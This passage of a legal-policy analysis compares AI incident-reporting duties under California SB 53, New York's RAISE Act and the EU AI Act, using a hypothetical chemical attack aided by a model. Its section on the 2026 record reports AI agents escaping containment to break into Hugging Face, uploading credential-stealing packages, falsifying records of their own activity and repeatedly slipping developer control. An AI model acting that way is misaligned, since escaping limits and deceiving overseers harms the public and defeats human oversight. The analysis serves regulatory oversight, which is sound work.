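The chronology would make it easier for the developer to show that the police told it too little on Monday to support a reasonable belief. The company's lawyers might worry that such a precise record would also help a regulator prove that a report was late, but the police have their own record of Monday's call, and the company's systems probably show when the employee opened the conversations. The lawyers can reduce the risk by keeping speculation about blame out of the document, since a court might order the company to hand it over.

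The developer also needs a policy for amending its state reports, because the laws leave this optional. A sensible policy would depend on the new information:

- If it could affect someone's safety, call the police immediately and then amend the reports.
- If it changes the reasons why the event qualifies, or shows that something in a report was wrong, amend within a day or two.
- If it only updates a figure, wait for the next filing and send all the offices the same update.

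Under this policy, the developer would tell New York about the third Albany death when it files in California on 17 March. It would report the other company's model to both states soon after 25 March, without waiting for the European deadline, because readers of the original reports might have assumed that the attackers used only one model. It should also send both states a short amendment with the final European report, because their last information about the failed safeguard would otherwise date from March.

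The police may ask the developer to keep some facts secret. Suppose the FBI is looking for a third man and doesn't want him to know. Neither the New York text nor the California text that Counsel Stack reproduces makes an exception to the reporting deadline for a police investigation. The developer can still file on time by leaving the man out of its short statement and adding him later. It should record the omission and the FBI's request in the chronology.

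Federal rules could eventually reduce the number of separate reports. California and New York can each designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to their own or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow that rule would satisfy the state duty by complying with it. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, sent at the same time as the originals, while California's clause doesn't mention copies. Neither state appears to have designated a rule yet.

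### Who decides and who signs

Neither state's reporting section specifies who must sign an incident report, so the company can choose. In this case, the company could not have met the New York deadline if only the committee had authority to file. Holding the committee's meeting on Thursday would have solved the problem this time, but it wouldn't help if an employee read the conversations on a Friday evening before a holiday weekend.

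A developer could let the incident lead on duty call the police without anyone's approval. A senior lawyer could sign the state reports, with a deputy to sign them at night or at weekends. Both would need access to the state portals. The executive responsible for systemic risk could sign the European reports, since the Code already requires the developer to describe in its safety framework how it allocates that responsibility.

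Different people may sign the reports, but one person should check them all against the chronology before they go out. That person can catch errors such as a lawyer describing a suspicion as a fact or an executive using last week's casualty figures. The signers should also read the evidence summary themselves. New York's good-faith exception covers a misleading statement only if it was reasonable, and someone who hadn't looked at the evidence would struggle to show that.

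The committee can still decide questions that take longer, such as whether the incident is resolved and whether to change the safety framework. It can also review a report after the lawyer files it and ask for an amendment.

JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written about the earlier version of the RAISE Act, predicted that New York's shorter deadline might lead companies to design their whole incident response around it. That would work for most of these filings, because a team that can report to New York by Friday morning should be able to meet the later deadlines. The emergency disclosure needs a faster procedure because it is due two days earlier.

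The National Law Review also suggests rehearsing with a simulated incident. A company could use a case like this one and start at 18:00 on a Friday, when the committee's members have gone home. The exercise would test whether the right person files with New York by 18:00 on Monday.

### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows how changing one fact would affect the seven filings. The first column of results uses the strict reading of the state laws.

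| Filing | 30 serious injuries in Albany instead of 55 | A customer's product sits between the model and the user | The developer hasn't signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency disclosure | Not required | 10:00 on 10 March | 10:00 on 3 March |
| New York report | Not required | 10:00 on 12 March | 10:00 on 5 March |
| First European report | 12 March | 19 March | Without undue delay |
| California report | Not required | 24 March | 17 March |
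| First intermediate report | 9 April | 16 April | No fixed date |
| Second intermediate report | 7 May | 14 May | No fixed date |
| Final European report | 19 July | 19 July | No fixed date |

**Fewer injuries.** If only 30 people were seriously injured, the Albany total of deaths and serious injuries would be 32, or 33 with the death in Antwerp. On the strict reading, there would be no critical safety incident, so the New York and California reports would not be required. The emergency disclosure would not be required either, even though the danger at the third site is the same. The developer could still warn the FBI voluntarily, and European law may require it to warn the Belgian police. The four European filings would not change because people have still died.

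On the broad reading, all seven filings are still required if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries were foreseeable. That would be easy to argue if several hundred people were in the conference centre. A developer that relies on the strict reading would have to follow the hospital figures closely. If 19 more people became seriously ill, the Albany total would reach 51, and New York's 72-hour reporting period would start when the developer learned of the new total.

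Suppose the attackers used another company's research app, which runs on the developer's model. The police contact the app company because its name is on the suspect's phone. The company's staff read the conversations on 2 March but don't tell the developer until 10:00 on Tuesday 9 March.

The developer still owes all seven filings, but the first six move back by a week. The final report doesn't move if the developer still resolves the incident on 20 May. (If the police have already removed the danger at the third site by 9 March, the emergency disclosure disappears and there are six filings.)

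The developer isn't late, but the police may have lost a week in which to protect the third site. The state laws don't require the app company to warn anyone unless it is itself a frontier developer. The developer could reduce the risk of such a delay by contractually requiring its customers to call the police themselves if lives are in danger. If the developer also stores the app's conversations and one of its own employees reads them on 2 March, the original dates apply.

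A company that hasn't signed the Code must make the same three American filings but has no fixed European deadlines. It must still make at least one European report, for a minimum of four filings. Article 55, as act legal quotes it, also covers "possible corrective measures", so the company would probably need to make a second European report when it finishes repairing the safeguard in May, because the engineers hadn't yet designed the repair when it made the first.

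The non-signatory may even have to report to the AI Office sooner than a signatory would, because by 10:00 on 5 March it has told New York about the deaths and the model's role and could send the AI Office the same facts that afternoon.

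## Missed reports, penalties and proposed changes

If the developer in the Albany and Antwerp case filed nothing, it could face penalties in California, New York and the EU. The EU fine could be far larger than the two state penalties combined.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
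| Who can face it | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Any provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Who brings the case | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission |
| Available | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2026 |

Suppose the developer has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion and missed both the 24-hour warning and the ordinary reports. If each failure is a separate violation, California could seek up to $2 million. New York could seek up to $4 million if the second failure counts as a "subsequent violation", which the New York State Senate's text doesn't define. The maximum penalty in the European Union would be $600 million.

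The actual penalties would probably be much lower, because all three laws tie the amount to how serious the violation was. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. The state penalty clauses mention neither intention nor negligence, so an honest mistake could in theory lead to a penalty.

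Neither California nor New York charges by the day for a late incident report. A report that is one day late and a report that never arrives are each arguably a single violation, and the difference affects only the size of the penalty. New York's daily charge of $1,000 applies to missing or false disclosure statements.

A company with billions in revenue could easily afford the state penalties, and would probably worry more about publicity and lawsuits from victims. New York's bill doesn't let victims sue over a violation of the Act itself, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty. But victims could still use a company's failure to warn in an ordinary negligence claim. If someone had attacked the third site in the Albany case, the people hurt there could argue that a call to the FBI would have protected them.

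### Smaller frontier developers

California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalty clauses cover only large developers. If a developer with $400 million in revenue, too small to count as large, concealed an attack that injured 60 people, it would break the law in both states but would not face the penalty for missed reports.

The legislatures may have intended this. SB 53's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, include the aim of not burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". But a company that has trained a frontier model is not behind the frontier, so that finding doesn't fully explain the exemption.

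An attorney general might be able to use older laws instead. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that violate another statute, and New York's attorney general can sue businesses for repeated or persistent illegal conduct. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve remedies under existing law. A small developer could argue that lawmakers chose to penalise only large companies and, in New York, that one missed report is not "repeated". Courts have not decided either point.

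The EU has no such exemption. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3% of turnover for providers whose turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of its turnover. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so a small company would be unlikely to pay the maximum for one late report.

### How anyone would discover a missed report

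Incident reports are confidential, so an outsider can't check whether a developer has filed one, though an employee is more likely to know. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that a frontier developer has broken the law. The protection also applies at small developers. If the company punishes such an employee, a court can award attorney's fees, and the company may have to prove that it would have taken the same action even if the employee hadn't reported it.

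The protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who reviews flagged conversations about poisons probably qualifies, but a contractor doing the same work doesn't. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, but New York's general labour law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

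### The public record in 2026

No critical safety incident report to Cal OES appears to be publicly known. Someone may still have filed one, since Cal OES won't publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. New York's reporting duty hasn't started. None of the three authorities appears to have penalised a developer for a missed incident report.

More is known about reports to the AI Office, mainly because OpenAI has disclosed some of them. The company reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki and informed the office about the break-in at Hugging Face. Neither case involved a chemical or biological weapon. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026), OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to the software package library RubyGems. Some tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not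 said whether it reported a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain these differences. "Serious harm to property" seems to mean physical damage, which a break-in to a computer system may not cause. The Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines don't bind the courts.

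The break-ins also show that an alarming event may not meet California's definition. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face after escaping the environment meant to contain them. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no evidence of either. Some of the agents falsified records of their own activity, so OpenAI might have had to report the attack as deception. But it would first have had to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and LawAI doubts that a developer can judge this with confidence.

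The same gap exists in biology. Suppose an AI agent in an automated laboratory escapes its developer's controls and tries to order material for a dangerous virus, but the supplier refuses. Because nobody is hurt, this would not be a reportable loss of control in California or New York.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint makes two claims against OpenAI, public nuisance and violation of the Unfair Competition Law. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and obstructing the investigation. OpenAI allegedly admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during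 testing, more than it had disclosed publicly.

News accounts of the complaint don't mention an allegation that OpenAI failed to send Cal OES a required report. The secrecy they describe concerns OpenAI's public statements and its answers to the attorney general's questions and subpoenas. A reporting failure could still be part of the unfair competition claim, because unfair competition law covers breaches of other statutes.

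The choice of older laws is understandable. If the 80 incidents injured nobody, most were probably not reportable under SB 53, and even a proven failure to report would carry a penalty of at most $1 million. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

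The state might bring a similar suit over a biological case that SB 53 doesn't cover. For example, if a company told the public that it reviewed every alert about weapons but ignored hundreds of them, the state could accuse it of misleading consumers even if nobody was poisoned.

### California's proposed changes

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53. He asked them how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent break-ins, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November 2026. Its four expert advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, according to Random Lengths News, a Californian newspaper.

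The report recommends that developers report more kinds of safety incident and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would cover the contractor who reviews conversations about poisons. It further recommends testing models independently and letting the state order an emergency shutdown.

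None of these proposals is law yet, so developers still have 15 days to report an incident. Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting".

In the Albany case, the developer learned the important facts at 10:00 on Tuesday 2 March. A 48-hour limit starting then would make the California report due at 10:00 on Thursday 4 March, 13 days earlier than under the present law and a day before the New York report is due. The developer would then have to organise its response around California's deadline.

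The shorter limit would also make the start of the reporting period more important. If lawmakers kept the word "discovering", a developer that reported three days late would have a strong incentive to argue that it had only suspected an incident until its laboratory or lawyers confirmed one. Copying New York's "reasonable belief" trigger would make that argument much harder.

Changing the deadline alone would do nothing for near misses, because developers don't have to report them. Wider definitions could help, but only if lawmakers go beyond the loss-of-control incidents that Newsom's order emphasised. When someone uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning, the model is usually doing what the user wants, so the incident doesn't involve a loss of control.

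LawAI has proposed amendments that would cover these cases. A developer would have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which its model materially contributed, if the harm fell within one of the law's catastrophic-risk categories, which include chemical and biological weapons. The threshold of 50 victims would no longer apply. Developers would also report near misses and any other incident they considered important to public safety, public health or national security.

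The table compares three versions of California's law. The middle column assumes that lawmakers add all loss-of-control incidents and nothing else.

| Event | Present law | Loss-of-control incidents added | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets past the safeguards and obtains dangerous instructions, but never uses them | No | No | Probably, as a near miss |
| Police arrest a plotter before anyone is hurt | No | No | Probably, as a near miss |
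| One person dies after a model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon | No, unless the attack put more than 50 people at risk, in which case the result is uncertain | Same as the present law | Yes |
| A thief copies the weights of an unreleased model, but nobody is hurt | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A model in a laboratory gets around its developer's controls, but nobody is hurt | No, unless it also meets the test for deception | Yes | Yes |

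LawAI's proposal would need a definition of "near miss". Without one, developers might report every blocked question about a toxin, or none. A sensible minimum might be that the model gave dangerous help and the user took a further step, such as buying materials or choosing a target. That would include the railway plot but exclude a novelist's question about poison. It would also exclude a user who obtained dangerous instructions and then did nothing, although the state might still want to know how that user got past the safeguards. Developers could report quarterly totals of those cases.

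The proposal would also require frontier developers to report qualifying incidents with any of their foundation models, including those below the computing threshold. California currently invites reports of incidents with models below the threshold but does not require them. The proposal would still not cover a biotechnology company that makes only a protein design tool, because that company is not a frontier developer.

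### High or low thresholds

California came close to adopting lower thresholds in 2024, when the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report certain events that increased the risk of disaster, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody had been hurt. According to CalMatters, Newsom thought the bill's restrictions could hold back innovation, though his objection wasn't specifically about incident reports. SB 53, the compromise that followed, gives developers 15 days and requires a report only after harm has occurred, except in cases of deception by a model. The changes recommended in November 2026 would bring California closer to SB 1047's approach.

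A good argument for high thresholds is that they limit the number of reports a state office must review. Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning biological research efforts in 30 days. If five companies each reported that many every month, the office would receive about 2,100 reports a year, most of them probably about legitimate scientists. An office with a handful of staff and no biologists could easily overlook a report of serious misuse.

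More reports would also put more sensitive information in government hands. California's legislature justified keeping incident reports confidential by finding that their contents could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if they became public. A report of a successful jailbreak is sensitive even without technical details, because readers learn that a particular company's safeguards have a weakness. Leaving them out reduces the risk, but every additional report is another document that someone could steal or leak.

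The argument for low reporting thresholds is that disasters happen too rarely to learn from them alone. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) summarises an expert report that Newsom commissioned before SB 53 passed. The expert report recommended a system similar to those in aviation and healthcare, in which developers must report incidents and users can do so voluntarily. Aviation regulators study near misses partly because there are few crashes. Chemical and biological attacks with AI help are rarer still, so an office that receives reports only of successful attacks may learn nothing for years.

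This argument seems stronger for near misses than for suspicions. A near miss shows which safeguard failed and how far the user got, which may help other developers, while a suspicious conversation often shows only that somebody asked a question. A lower threshold for harm also seems justified. If a model gave expert-level help with a chemical attack that killed three people, that seems serious enough to require a report to the state.

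To help the government act on reports, LawAI proposes letting Cal OES send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to a reported weakness, compel records and testimony, and hire outside experts. It would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a company could otherwise avoid reporting near misses by not looking for them.

LawAI argues that the European Commission could clarify some of this without new legislation, by amending its guidelines to confirm that a near miss is reportable if it reveals a material increase in systemic risk, including chemical and biological risk. LawAI also suggests protecting companies from sanctions for incidents they report, as happens in aviation, or at least promising them more lenient treatment. Lenient treatment would probably be enough for honest mistakes. Full protection would be harder to defend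 if a company had ignored repeated warnings about a user who later poisoned someone.

### Using one federal standard

California and New York can each designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own reporting rules, and a developer can then choose to follow that standard instead. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of its federal report at the same time, so the developer still files twice but fills out only one form. California doesn't require a copy, so Cal OES might have to rely on federal officials to pass the report on.

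Either state can designate a federal guidance document, even if following it is voluntary. Once a developer chooses to follow a designated document, failing to meet its standards violates state law.

Neither state appears to have designated a standard, and there is no obvious candidate. The planned federal rule on cyberattacks wouldn't be equivalent for a poisoning, because it concerns attacks on computer systems. Being non-binding wouldn't in itself disqualify the agreement on responsible AI development that major companies signed at the White House, but the agreement would have to count as a federal guidance document and set out standards for reporting critical safety incidents. A future standard would also need something like the 24-hour emergency warning, because the states' equivalence test covers that duty as well as the ordinary report.

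### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress could go further and pre-empt the state laws, replacing or blocking them with federal law, but it had not done so by mid-November 2026. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, from the California Attorney General's office, describes two earlier attempts. In July 2025, Congress rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. That November, a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, and Congress left the proposal out of the final version.

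President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers should keep following SB 53 unless Congress or a court says otherwise. The House bill that would restrict new state reporting duties was still under revision in November 2026.

The effect of pre-emption would depend on whether Congress replaced the state laws. If Congress created a national reporting duty, the developer in the Albany case could send one American report instead of several. If Congress blocked the state duties without replacing them, the developer would not have to file an incident report with any American regulator for an attack that killed or seriously injured 57 people in New York. It would still have to report to the AI Office in Brussels.

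SB 53 already gives way where federal law pre-empts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a developer tests a model for biological weapons capabilities for the Defense Department under a contract that forbids disclosure, it might be unable to report an incident from that work to Cal OES. New York's bill has no exception for federal contracts.

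### A shared format for Europe and the states

The state clauses accept only federal standards, so a report to the AI Office can't satisfy California or New York. The AI Act also doesn't let a developer replace its European report with an American one. No mutual recognition agreement covers these reports, so the developer in the Albany case has to file separately in the EU and the United States.

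Such an agreement would be difficult to design. Recognition works best when both systems require reports of roughly the same events, but one death can be enough to require a report in the EU, while the state laws are concerned with mass casualties. The EU would therefore often have no American report to recognise. The US Constitution is also an obstacle, because it bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for at least some of their binding agreements with foreign governments. Only the federal government could easily negotiate recognition with the EU, and it has no equivalent reporting system.

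A common reporting format is more realistic. The OECD's 2025 framework, *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, and governments can adapt it to their own laws. The Commission said it sought to align its draft guidance on Article 73 with the framework. LawAI reports that OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting.

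The framework would help record the facts that every authority needs, such as when the incident happened, what harm it caused and which AI system was involved. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm. A shared form could use this term to record near misses, even if only some recipients required them to be reported.

But the OECD designed the framework for all kinds of AI incidents, from biased recruitment software to car crashes. A version for chemical and biological misuse would need extra fields for the stage of weapon development, the kind of help the model gave and any remaining danger, as well as a separate, secure route for technical details. California and New York would still require reports to include why the event is a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use.

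A shared form also can't determine when a report is due or whether an event is serious enough to report. The OECD leaves those legal choices to each government. The AI Office, Cal OES and the DFS office could still agree on a common set of basic fields. New York could start by using its rulemaking power to copy the relevant fields from the Commission's template. A developer could then write one factual description of an attack and attach a short legal explanation for each recipient.
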